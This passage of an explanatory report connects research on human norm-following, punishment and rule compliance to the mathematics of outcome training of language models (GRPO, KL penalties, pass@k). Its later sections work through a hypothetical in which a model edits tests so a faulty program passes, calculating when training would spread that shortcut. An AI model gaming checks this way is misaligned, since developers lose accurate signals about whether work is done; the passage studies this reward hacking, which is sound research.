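Populations that punished more in early training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 with only the useful taboo and −0.39 when the pointless taboo was added, though the weaker correlation could be due to chance. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the benefit of the pointless taboo tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, because there were more kinds of berry or the poison acted more slowly. The trend was uneven, so the benefit probably depends on the details of the simulated world.

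The simulations show that reward learning can produce both enforcement and obedience. They don't explain where the rules or the motive to punish come from, because the experimenters chose the taboos and rewarded agents for punishing. That reward also removes the second-order free-rider problem, since an agent that doesn't punish misses out on 15 points.

### Following a norm when no one is watching

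People often follow norms when nobody could catch them. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, mentions tipping in a restaurant to which one will never return, and giving money to a stranger in an anonymous experiment. Internalisation, introduced earlier as adopting a norm as one's own value, would account for this. It adds a term to the inequality:

q × F + m > c

Here m is the discomfort a person feels at breaking the norm. It acts as a penalty that is certain to apply, because people know when they have broken the norm. In the public goods example, with c at 5 and F at 20, a player with m at 3 complies when the chance of inspection is above 10%, instead of 25%. If m is above 5, the player complies without any inspection.

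*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes measuring internalisation by how much compliance depends on outside reward. Full compliance under constant observation reveals little about m. Because payoff learning lags, a test without observation has to run long enough for old habits to fade.

Chudek and Henrich attribute internalisation to an evolved norm psychology. In their view, over generations of living among norms and punishers, people evolved a genetic disposition to learn local rules and care about them. In the 2006 account that Heyes takes as the standard statement of this view, Sripada and Stich argue that norms exist in every society, that children grasp them early and that people follow them for their own sake. The content of the norms still comes from the surrounding culture.

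*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (Kido and Takezawa, 2024) reproduces and extends Gavrilets and Richerson's simulation of how such a disposition could evolve. Each simulated person inherits a weight that they give to a norm compared with their material payoff. The weights start at 5% or less. Within a group, people who care only about payoffs have more offspring, but groups that cooperate more are more likely to survive and multiply.

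Average weights rose to between 20% and 40% under norms that encouraged punishment, and more than 80% of people then cooperated. Norms that strongly encouraged cooperation tended to fail. When the norm valued cooperating twice as much as punishing, only about 3% of people cooperated. Kido and Takezawa argue that free riders exploit people who have internalised cooperation, whereas people who have internalised punishment lower the payoff from free riding.

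In the successful societies, some people had internalised the norm and punished offenders even though this lowered their own payoffs. The rest were selfish and cooperated to avoid punishment. A society can therefore follow a norm almost completely even if many of its members would drop it as soon as the punishers left.

Heyes agrees that norms are important but doubts that people inherit genetic mechanisms specifically for them. In her account, much of norm-following relies on general processes, such as learning from reward, used for many purposes in many species. Children then develop the explicit part, which includes reasoning about rules, through contact with other people. She calls this explicit part a cognitive gadget, meaning a mental skill that culture passes on and shapes.

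Early punishment is a hard case for the account in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, because children of three already protest when a puppet plays a game the wrong way. The paper's simple explanation is that people and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises. Behaviour that adults approve of is usually common, so a child who sees a breach feels uneasy and becomes less friendly to whoever committed it, even without any idea of a rule.

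Critics reply that such a simple account may count too much behaviour as normative. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* gives the example of female fruit flies, which copy one another's mate preferences and so create local traditions, and raises the question of whether Heyes would call those traditions normative. They would not meet the definition used here, because the flies aren't known to expect conformity from one another or to punish departures from it. But the objection shows that socially learned regularity isn't enough to establish norm-following, in flies or in software.

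The two theories differ on whether reward can make a learner without human genes internalise norms. If internalisation needs an evolved norm psychology, training an artificial agent with penalties should teach it only to avoid the penalties, and its compliance should fade once it learns that nobody is checking. If general learning can build the whole capacity for internalisation, the right history of rewards could create an agent that follows norms even when unobserved.

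In one test, Köster and colleagues switched off learning and placed trained agents one at a time in an empty room with a single berry. The agents still tended to avoid taboo berries, including the harmless one, although nobody was there to punish them. This seems to favour Heyes, but the agents may have been carrying ordinary caution into a new setting. In the world where they had trained, an offender kept its altered colour until another agent punished it, so eating a taboo berry in private had never been safe. A better test would let them keep learning in a world where private breaches leave no trace. The compliance inequality predicts that they would start eating the harmless berry, unless training had given them something equivalent to m.

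A language model has no inherited norm psychology, so it must learn any norms of its own from human text or from its rewards. Heyes's account allows for this, but later learning may also undo those norms. She argues that parents, teachers and lawyers have to recreate the capacity for norms in each generation. The counterpart for a model would be training that keeps responding to breaches of norms. An automatic check on the final answer doesn't do this unless the developer adds a penalty for breaches.

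## Experiments on people who copy the majority or the successful

The theory predicts that people in a social dilemma cooperate less if they copy high earners than if they copy the majority. Behaviour alone rarely shows whether someone is copying others, or whom, because a person who stops contributing could be copying the majority, copying a successful defector or reacting to their own earnings. Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, addressed this problem by selling information to participants and recording what each one bought.

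### Majority-watchers and success-watchers

The 200 participants, mostly students, played in groups of five at the University of Groningen. They made 20 rounds of choices in each of four settings, including a social dilemma, a coordination game and an evasion game. Before each choice, they could pay a small fee for up to four facts about their groupmates, each giving one person's choice or earnings. With four facts, they could see what all four groupmates had just done, or what two of them had done and earned. About 87% of requests took one of these two forms. Of the 145 people who bought information in all three social settings, 69 mostly looked at everyone's choices in every setting, 23 mostly looked at earnings, and the other 53 varied.

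A month later, the experimenters brought back 160 of these people and used what they had looked at to sort them into 16 groups of majority-watchers, 8 of success-watchers and 8 mixed groups. In the social dilemma, the majority-watchers cooperated considerably more than the success-watchers, and the mixed groups fell in between. The majority-watchers also earned more, because each act of cooperation raised everyone else's earnings.

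In the first round, before anyone had seen any information, 36% of majority-watchers and 35% of success-watchers cooperated. This suggests that the gap came from how people learned rather than how generous they were at the start. However, with 80 people in one group and 40 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points. The experimenters also didn't assign anyone a way of learning, so some other trait might lead people both to watch earnings and to defect. But when van den Berg and colleagues gave simulated players simplified versions of the participants' responses, these were enough to produce the gap.

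People who had seen earnings behaved much like the payoff-biased copiers in the models, switching when the other option had paid substantially more. People who had seen choices matched the theory less closely, and their response depended on what they had just done. Cooperators were more likely to continue if they saw more cooperators. Defectors went back to cooperating 35% of the time, however many cooperators they saw. Defectors who bought no information did so only 16% of the time, so the buyers may already have been thinking of changing.

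Van den Berg and colleagues therefore caution that their majority-watchers were not conformists in the standard sense. Only 36% cooperated at the start, so conformist copying would have pulled the groups further towards defection, but cooperation stayed at intermediate levels. The experiment supports the prediction that copying success erodes cooperation, but it is not evidence that conformity protects it.

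The mix of learners also differs between countries. *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making* reports that Chinese participants were less inclined than British ones to follow the majority and more inclined to copy the choices that had earned their peers more. A result from Dutch students may therefore not apply to people in general.

### Learning from one's own earnings

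Both kinds of learner in Groningen could buy information, so comparing them cannot show whether watching the majority raises cooperation or only lowers it less than watching earnings does. *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2017) included players who received no information. Seeing what others did never raised contributions to a public goods game and usually lowered them. Contributions were lowest when people could see how successful players behaved, and people preferred copying those players to copying common behaviour. By the last round, the median contribution was below 3 units out of 20 in every treatment with information, and zero in five of the eight social learning treatments. Those eight had only 24 participants each, so their exact ranking means little.

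Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West also found that, among players who had no idea what their groupmates had given, those who had given less than their groupmates tended to give more in the next round. Someone who gives 2 units out of 20 has far more room to move up than down, but an analyst who saw only the numbers might conclude that this person was copying the group.

In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (2022), Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated two kinds of feedback that experimenters usually show together. Their 616 participants in Lausanne played nine rounds of a public-goods game in fixed groups of four. Each participant had 20 units per round and got back 0.4 units for every unit the group contributed. After each round, some saw their own earnings, some saw their groupmates' contributions, some saw both and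 some saw neither. Nobody saw anyone else's earnings, so the experiment tested learning from one's own payoffs, not payoff-biased copying.

| Feedback after each round | Number of groups | Fall in contributions per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.0 points |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | 1.9 points |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 points |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 points |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only contributions. The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. A player who understands the game can work out their earnings from the group's contributions, so showing the earnings as well gives them no new information. Yet contributions fell significantly faster when earnings were also shown, which suggests that many players had not understood the game and were learning from results.

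Other tasks in the same experiment supported the same conclusion. Before the main game, participants played one round with three computers that chose at random, so a contribution cost the player money and helped nobody. In that round, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41%. After the main game, the average had dropped to between 27% and 35%, depending on the feedback people had received. Only a quarter of participants knew that the most profitable choice didn't depend on what others gave. When playing with people, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, and 28% to avoid unequal outcomes.

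Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' contributions negligible, which is too strong. They had only 21 groups without feedback, and their margin of error is wide enough that seeing others' contributions could speed up the decline in giving by as much as 2.2 points per round, which is more than the effect of displaying earnings.

A purer test of payoff learning hides the other people from each participant. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, Burton-Chellew and West (2022) describe experiments in which people put virtual coins into a "black box" and got an uncertain number back. Unknown to them, they were playing a public goods game with each other. They put in 40–50% of their coins at first, but only about 15% by the 16th round. Contributions followed almost the same pattern in groups who knew they were playing with people.

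The black box is probably the closest human counterpart to RLVR, because players have nobody to copy, help or punish and learn only from their own rewards. Such learning can be slow. When each coin returned 0.8 coins instead of 0.4, or the group had 12 members instead of 3, a player's own choice had little visible effect on what they got back. After 16 rounds, people in these conditions were still contributing about half of their coins. In games of 40 rounds, their contributions fell to 31% and 27%.

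Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, found the same pattern in other researchers' data. Across 237 published games, contributions fell more slowly where people had less influence over their own earnings. Steady cooperation over a few rounds may therefore mean only that the players haven't yet noticed that cooperating lowers their earnings.

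### Disappointed cooperators

Many economists explain the decline differently. They think most people are conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute as long as others do. When some players contribute little, the conditional cooperators feel let down and cut back, which leads others to cut back too. This can happen even if everyone understands the game perfectly. Suppose four players each start by contributing half of their money, and then each gives 90% of the others' average contribution in the previous round. By the ninth round they contribute 22%. Payoff learners produce much the same curve, so we can't tell from the decline alone which account is right.

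To remove confusion as a reason for contributing, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told about half of their 93 participants that contributing nothing would maximise their own income whatever the others did, and explained why. Over ten rounds, these people still contributed 37% of their money, compared with 46% among those who read only the standard instructions. The experimenters also asked participants how much they would give at each possible level of contribution by others, and classified 67% of the informed group and 60% of the uninformed group as conditional cooperators.

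Neither difference was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show that the explanation had no effect. Without further statistical adjustment, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 17 percentage points or more in contributions. The extra paragraph also didn't significantly improve people's answers to questions about the game, so some may have remained confused. Even so, contributions of 37% are hard to explain if cooperation is only a mistake that a clear explanation would correct.

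Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained their participants more thoroughly. Participants contributed more when playing with humans than with computers, which suggests concern for other people. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) disputed this conclusion in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*. Wang and colleagues had required participants to pass a quiz on the incentives before playing, which the experiments they were challenging had not required. Their result shows that people who understand the game can still care about others, but it can't show how many untrained players were confused.

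Two further experiments suggest that neither account is complete. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with one that gave players limited information, and concluded that simple learning can't reproduce the way contributions usually change. In *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020), Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral argue that changing beliefs about other players can't fully explain the decline in contributions either. Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite that paper as finding that the preference for matching others weakens with experience.

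The best-supported conclusion is that feedback about earnings speeds up the loss of cooperation, because Burton-Chellew and Guérin assigned the feedback at random. The claim that people cooperate mainly because they are confused has weaker support. Why people stop cooperating matters for the theory, because a disappointed cooperator would contribute again among reliable partners, while a selfish player who had learned the game would exploit them.

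### The cooperation people bring with them

In *Social Learning Strategies and Cooperative Behaviour* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2021), 286 people played six rounds of a game online in groups of four. Each player could contribute up to 10 units to a pot that the experimenters doubled. In half of the conditions, nobody earned anything for the round unless the pot reached 10 units. Some participants could see the group's average contribution, the highest earner's choice and the choice of whoever had scored best in an earlier quiz, which let them copy the majority, the successful or the prestigious.

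When the researchers compared eight statistical models of participants' behaviour, the two that predicted best both included payoff-biased copying, while models with conformity did poorly. However, the differences were small, and a model with no copying predicted almost as well. Average contributions stayed at around 6 units throughout. Most of the variation came from how inclined people already were to cooperate before the experiment. *Social learning and cooperative behaviour*, Watson's doctoral thesis, reports similar results across several studies, with payoff bias the strongest form of copying but a minor influence overall.

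These results are more compatible with the black box experiments than they seem. Six rounds is a short time, and each unit contributed returned half a unit, so players gained relatively little by defecting. Watson and colleagues also ran two simulations of what would happen later. In one, simulated people kept their general propensities and went on copying each other as the participants had, and contributions settled at 5.7 units. In the other, payoffs gradually changed those propensities, and cooperation fell towards zero. A propensity to cooperate can therefore outweigh the tendency to copy successful people for a long time, but only if rewards don't change that propensity.

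### Following a rule for nothing

In all of these games, cooperating and following a norm are hard to tell apart. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, separated the two by testing whether people follow a rule that benefits nobody. Participants move a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They start with a dollar's worth of money and lose some of it every second. The instructions state that going straight through earns the most, but that the rule is to wait for the light to turn green. Waiting costs 50–60% of the money. In the basic version, participants are alone and anonymous, and breaking the rule harms no one and carries no penalty.

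Across experiments with 14,034 people, 55–70% followed the rule in this basic version. The rate was 70% in the simplest form and 58% when participants first had to answer questions about what waiting would cost, so some compliance came from inattention or habit. But 60% still waited when the experimenters replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross, so familiarity with real traffic lights wasn't the main reason people complied.

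Gächter and colleagues explain compliance by four motives: respect for the rule itself, incentives, social expectations and social preferences (concern for how one's actions affect others). They call the framework CRISP, after conformity and the four motives. In the basic task, breaking the rule pays and hurts nobody, so only respect for the rule and social expectations remain as reasons to wait.

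Expectations can affect people even when they are alone. Observers typically guessed that 60% of people would wait, and 90% of observers thought most people would consider a breach socially inappropriate. So this arbitrary rule comes close to being a norm in the sense used here, although nobody enforces it. To separate expectations from respect for the rule, the experimenters asked participants whether they would wait if almost nobody else did, if a few did, and so on up to almost everyone. They asked the same question for different levels of disapproval of breaches. About 23% would wait in every case, which Gächter and colleagues treat as a lower bound on respect for the rule. About 30% would wait only if enough others complied or disapproved.

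Bad examples had more influence than good ones. In a second round, 77% of people who played alone waited at the red light, compared with 55% of those who watched six others run it. Watching six others wait made little difference. Some of the effect lasted, and people who had watched rule-breakers were more likely to break the rule when they next played alone.

The experimenters then restored the missing motives one at a time. They first cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross if a participant broke the rule, and then added a chance that the rule-breaker would lose all their earnings.

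| Consequence of a breach | Share who waited | Share who would wait regardless of others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 27% |
| A charity loses a dollar | 61% | 39% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% | 41% |
| The same, plus a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% | 57% |

Under the compliance inequality, a penalty of this size makes waiting more profitable once the chance of punishment passes 50–60%. The 10% chance was far below that and had almost no effect, while the 90% chance raised compliance by 16 points. Incentives therefore worked roughly as the inequality predicts, but most people already complied without them. In the terms used earlier, their discomfort at breaking the rule outweighed the money they lost by waiting, which was little more than half a dollar.

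Compliance also didn't fade with practice. Among people who played alone three times after answering the questions about costs, 50% waited in the first round, 63% in the second and 59% in the third. This differs sharply from the public goods games, but it isn't a strong test of payoff learning, because there were only three rounds and the instructions had already told participants that they would earn more by breaking the rule. Compliance might fall in a longer experiment. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* predicts that people respond at first to disapproval that carries no penalty, then learn that they can safely ignore it.

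Gächter and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were mostly American online workers, that patient people found the rule easier to follow, and that an experimenter had set the rule. Obeying an experimenter may differ from following a norm that developed among equals, but it is quite similar to a language model obeying a developer who tells it not to edit a test.

### From participants to models

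We can infer little about RLVR from the experiments on copying successful people, because RLVR never shows a model what other learners earn. The black box experiment is closer to RLVR, and its results fit the prediction that a learner that sees only its own rewards will stop contributing, at a speed that depends on how clearly the rewards reflect its choices. But the players didn't know that their coins could help anyone, so they weren't breaking a norm when they stopped. The results show how learning from payoffs removes cooperation, but not whether it would also overcome a rule that the learner knows about.

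Rewards also affect people and models differently. A participant can notice that defecting earns more and still decide that fairness matters more. Reinforcement learning changes the model's tendencies directly, which makes it more like Watson and colleagues' second simulation, in which payoffs changed the propensity to cooperate. That simulation assumed that nothing counteracted the effect of payoffs. Experiments on people can't show whether anything does in a language model.

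Giving a model the traffic-light task and counting how often it waits would not help much either, because participants lose money by waiting, while a model that only describes waiting loses nothing. A base model might wait in about 60% of attempts because it had learned how people behave, which would be evidence that it resembles people, not that it respects rules. A closer equivalent would be to state the rule in the model's instructions, reward the model during training for running the light, and track how often it still waited as training went on.

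## How outcome training changes a language model

When a developer rewards a language model for breaking a norm, how soon the model stops following it depends on how often it broke the norm before training, how much reward that earns, and whether anything holds the model to its old behaviour. The mathematics of training shows how these factors combine. For example, a model might have to make a faulty program pass its tests. It might repair the program, the customary method, in 99% of attempts and take the shortcut of editing the tests in the other 1%.

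### Two objectives

Let x be a prompt, y a response and π(y|x) the probability that the model produces that response. Imitation minimises

−average of log π(y|x), where demonstrators wrote y

Outcome training minimises

−average of A(x, y) × log π(y|x), where the model wrote y

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) contrasts the two. The advantage, A, measures how much better a response scored than the model's other responses to the same prompt.

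A perfect imitator would edit the tests as often as the demonstrators do. The outcome objective contains no human text. People affect it only through the reward they design and through the model's starting probabilities, which determine what the model tries. Bhaskar and colleagues write both RLHF and RLVR as maximising average reward.

A low temperature affects a model's choices much as conformity would. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, the model chooses a 1% option only about 0.01% of the time. This can hide rare habits from anyone who tests at a lower temperature than the one used in training. For example, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models at a temperature of 1 and tested them at 0.6. If a model edited the tests only when it chose a particular token with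 a probability of 1%, it would do so about once in 100 attempts during training, but only about once in 2,100 at their test temperature.

### One update, step by step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR. It is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the model's weights in the direction that most increases average reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one update into four steps:

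1. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, say eight.
2. A checker scores each response, here 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing.
3. The algorithm converts scores to advantages by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages become less likely.

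The updated model then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose seven of the eight responses try to repair the program and one edits the tests. The table shows the advantage of each response on an ordinary problem, where four of the repairs pass, and on a hard problem, where none do.

| Problem | Repairs that pass | Repairs that fail | Edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Four, +0.77 each | Three, −1.29 each | One, +0.77 |
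| Hard | None | Seven, −0.38 each | One, +2.65 |

On the ordinary problem, training reinforces the shortcut exactly as much as an honest repair. On the hard problem, it reinforces the shortcut more than three times as strongly, because the shortcut is the only success. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving more weight to questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. If all eight responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

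*Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) states that every token in a response has the same advantage. Training therefore also reinforces whatever else a successful response contained, such as a comment claiming that the original test was wrong.

Two optional terms in the training objective slow changes to the model, and *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives a version of the GRPO objective with both. Clipping removes the incentive to change a response's probability by more than a set proportion, often about 20%, in one update, but changes can still add up over many updates. A KL penalty lowers the objective as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

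### From reward to the payoff-biased equation

With two options, the model's probability of following a norm is p = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the score its network gives to following the norm minus the score it gives to breaking it. This conversion of scores into probabilities is called a softmax. A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so it raises average reward by p(1 − p) times the difference in payoffs. A policy gradient changes z in proportion to that gain. Converting the change in z back into a change in p brings in p(1 − p) again:

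Δp = b [p(1 − p)]² (payoff of A − payoff of B)

This is the payoff-biased equation with p(1 − p) squared. Norms therefore spread or decline under the same conditions as before, but rare behaviour spreads more slowly. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) derived the extra factor for any number of options and changed one line of the algorithm to remove it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) also finds that ordinary gradient ascent approximates the payoff-biased equation, which biologists call the replicator equation. A variant called natural gradient ascent reproduces it exactly.

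GRPO falls between the two because it divides by the standard deviation. When one option always passes and the other never does, Rad and colleagues' equation raises p(1 − p) to the power of 3/2. The table shows how fast a rewarded option's share grows at different levels, relative to its speed at 50%.

| Share of attempts | Payoff-biased equation | Plain policy gradient | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
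| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 36% | 13% | 22% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

When GRPO raises an option's probability from 1% to 50%, the rise from 1% to 10% takes almost three-quarters of the training time. A developer who checked halfway through would still find the option rare.

An experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the outcome depends on how often a model produces the rewarded answer before training. The researchers rewarded models for producing a particular film quote. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it in 3.5% of attempts, made little progress for 40 steps and then reached 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.3% to 0.7%. Qwen3-8B never produced the quote in 10,000 attempts before training and never learned it. These models differ in other ways, but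 when the researchers first used imitation to teach Qwen3-8B to produce the quote in 43% of attempts, the same reward raised that to 100%.

Plain GRPO also contains a force that resembles conformity. Rad and colleagues' analysis implies that when several methods are correct, the one that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. With two correct methods, their equation for the more common one's share of correct answers, y, reduces to

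Δy = k y(1 − y)(2y − 1)

This has the same form as conformist copying, with k in place of the strength of conformity. The force fades as the model stops making mistakes, because the advantages shrink to zero. Until then, outcome training should strengthen any majority custom that doesn't reduce reward, such as the usual way of laying out a proof. It would also remove harmless minority customs, making the model less varied than the people it learned from.

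### What a KL penalty protects

The KL divergence between a new model and an old one is the average of log(new probability/old probability) over the new model's responses. It is zero if the two behave identically. Training with a KL penalty of weight B maximises

average reward − B × KL divergence from the old model

Let q be an option's new probability, p its old one and r its reward. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one option to another must leave the total unchanged. This requires r − B log(q/p) to be equal for every option, so

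new probability is proportional to old probability × exp(reward/B)

Rad and colleagues obtain the same formula and show that for small steps it gives the payoff-biased equation exactly, without the extra factor.

Suppose repairs pass 60% of the time and edited tests always pass. If B is 0.1, the 0.4 difference in average reward multiplies the odds of editing by e⁴, or about 55. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 55 to 99, so the model edits the tests about 36% of the time. Halving B squares the multiplier to almost 3,000.

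| | Share of edited tests, B = 0.1 | Share of edited tests, B = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs pass 60% of the time, edits always | 36% | 97% |
| Both pass equally often | 1% | 1% |
| Repairs pass 60% of the time, and half the edits are caught and score zero | 0.4% | 0.1% |

When neither method earns more reward, the penalty keeps each method's share where it was. When the shortcut earns more, a modest change in B can determine whether it stays in the minority or becomes the majority. Catching half of the edits supports the norm more than doubling the penalty does, because repairing the program then earns more reward than the shortcut.

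The calculation assumes that each repair has a 60% chance of passing, which the model can't influence. If some repairs always pass and others always fail, training can teach the model to write the ones that pass, and at B = 0.1 the rate of edited tests rises only to 1.7%. But the 60% might instead mean that the model can repair six programs in ten and can't repair the other four. If it can tell them apart, it will edit the tests over 99% of the time on the programs it can't repair and 1% of the time on the rest, or about 40% overall. The pressure on a norm therefore depends on whether the model has an honest way to succeed on each problem, which an average pass rate doesn't show.

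The reference model also has to stay fixed. If developers replace it once with the newly trained model and train again at B = 0.1, the odds multiply by 55 a second time and edits reach 97%, the same result as halving the penalty.

Many developers use a very small penalty or none. Yue and colleagues removed the penalty when they compared six algorithms, and tried a weight of 0.001 in a separate test. At that weight, the formula, taken at face value, would multiply the odds of editing by e⁴⁰⁰. The penalty would offer no protection, and editing would be limited only by the length of training and the chance that the model ever tries the shortcut.

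Without a penalty, training shifts the model toward whichever method passes more often. Rad and colleagues studied checkers that wrongly pass some bad solutions and wrongly fail some good ones. They predicted that good solutions would become more common as long as they passed more often than bad ones, and that a noisier checker would only slow this down. When they added random errors to the scoring of Python programs written by a small Qwen model, the model went from improving to getting worse at the predicted point. In the present example, edited tests would replace repairs because they pass more often, but they would disappear if the checker caught half of them.

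### How far training moves models

Outcome training often leaves a model closer to its starting point than imitation does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, once by imitating demonstrations and once by GRPO with no KL penalty. They then tested it on unrelated tasks, including general knowledge, common sense and following instructions. Scores on these unrelated tasks hardly changed as GRPO improved the new skill, but they fell much more when imitation improved it.

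The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a toy experiment, where a small network was shown a digit and had to answer with any digit of the same parity (even or odd).

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to the source of the training text. The divergence was smaller when the model learned from its own responses than when it learned from those of people or other models, whether or not the training used failures as negative examples. Reward wasn't essential, since in the toy experiment a network that imitated the correct answers closest to its existing behaviour forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning.

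*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. Even entirely correct demonstrations can have a distinctive style, and learning that style can disrupt what the model learned earlier. The proof covers only a simple model that outputs a single token.

These results are evidence against the simple view that imitation keeps a model close to human norms and reward pulls it away. But how far a model moves from its starting point doesn't show how far it is from human norms. A model that began with bad habits and then imitated considerate people would change a lot, for the better. The tests of forgetting also measured mostly skills and knowledge. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports safety and helpfulness scores, which are closer to norms. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, models' scores fell as their KL divergence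 from the starting model grew, although larger models lost less.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends at the policy closest to the starting model among those that always earn the reward, even without a penalty for moving away from that model. This protects a norm only if following it can earn full reward. For example, if no honest repair of the code passes the tests, every policy that always earns the reward edits the tests, including the closest one.

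### Whether outcome training adds new behaviour

If outcome training can only amplify what a model already does, developers could check for unwanted behaviour beforehand by sampling the base model many times. Yue and colleagues tested this idea on problem-solving using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

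Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, training raised the average success rate on a single attempt from 26% to 42% but reduced the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

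The base models were also already likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. By contrast, training on a stronger model's written reasoning did expand the range of problems a model could solve. Imitation can therefore introduce new behaviour more easily than reward can, because the demonstrator has already found it.

A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 didn't prevent the loss of variety. The success rate on one attempt stayed about the same, but the success rate within 128 attempts was much lower.

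Several studies support the view that RLVR mostly selects from existing behaviour. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training, when it always chose its most likely next token, and right afterwards. The untrained model solved every one at least once in 64 attempts. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) matched the gains of reinforcement learning in mathematics with a method that uses far less compute and makes adjustments only where the base model is uncertain. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed what models wrote without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors.

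Clay and colleagues dispute that this is a limit of reinforcement learning itself. They trained a model on a single competition problem that it had solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the right answer raised the success rate to 10%, while giving partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. Some of the resulting solutions combined steps differently from the standard solution.

This shows how much a more detailed reward can speed up learning. It is weak evidence of a new ability, because a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts. When Clay and colleagues first suppressed the right answer until it never appeared, the model learned many of the intermediate steps from partial credit but still no complete solution.

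Longer training may be more likely to produce new behaviour. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) contrasts Yue and colleagues' results with those of ProRL, a project whose researchers argue that prolonged training enabled a model to solve problems the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL's gains continued on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks and levelled off on others.

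*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Models tend to rely on features they already have, so they improve mainly on easy problems. Training on hard problems can help them solve problems they couldn't before, but they then forget how to solve some of the easy ones. An overall score can hide both changes.

Most of these experiments used small models and mathematics problems, but developers now train on a larger scale. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on two language models, describes a single reinforcement learning run for the larger model that used thousands of chips and cost $2.6 million. The model's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 58 to 73 during that run. The report doesn't test whether the base model could have reached the same solutions with more attempts.

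Sampling a base model should therefore reveal many of the shortcuts that outcome training might amplify, but shortcuts may still emerge in training even if sampling finds none. The training run may draw millions of responses, far more than a developer would normally inspect, and partial rewards can lead a model step by step to behaviour it never showed at first.

### How a small average hides a large change

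In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a base model with two RLVR-trained versions, token by token, on competition mathematics. In one version, next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions. In the other, trained with looser clipping and no KL penalty, they were almost unchanged at more than 83%. Fine-tuning on demonstrations changed many more positions.

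The few changes had large effects. The team let the base model write solutions but substituted a trained model's token at some of the positions where the two disagreed most. Replacing about 4% of tokens, or 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the level of the more lightly changed model. Replacing about 8% matched the other model's 44%. Conversely, putting the base model's choices into about 5% of positions in the more lightly changed model's solutions, or 10% in the other model's, eliminated the gains from training.

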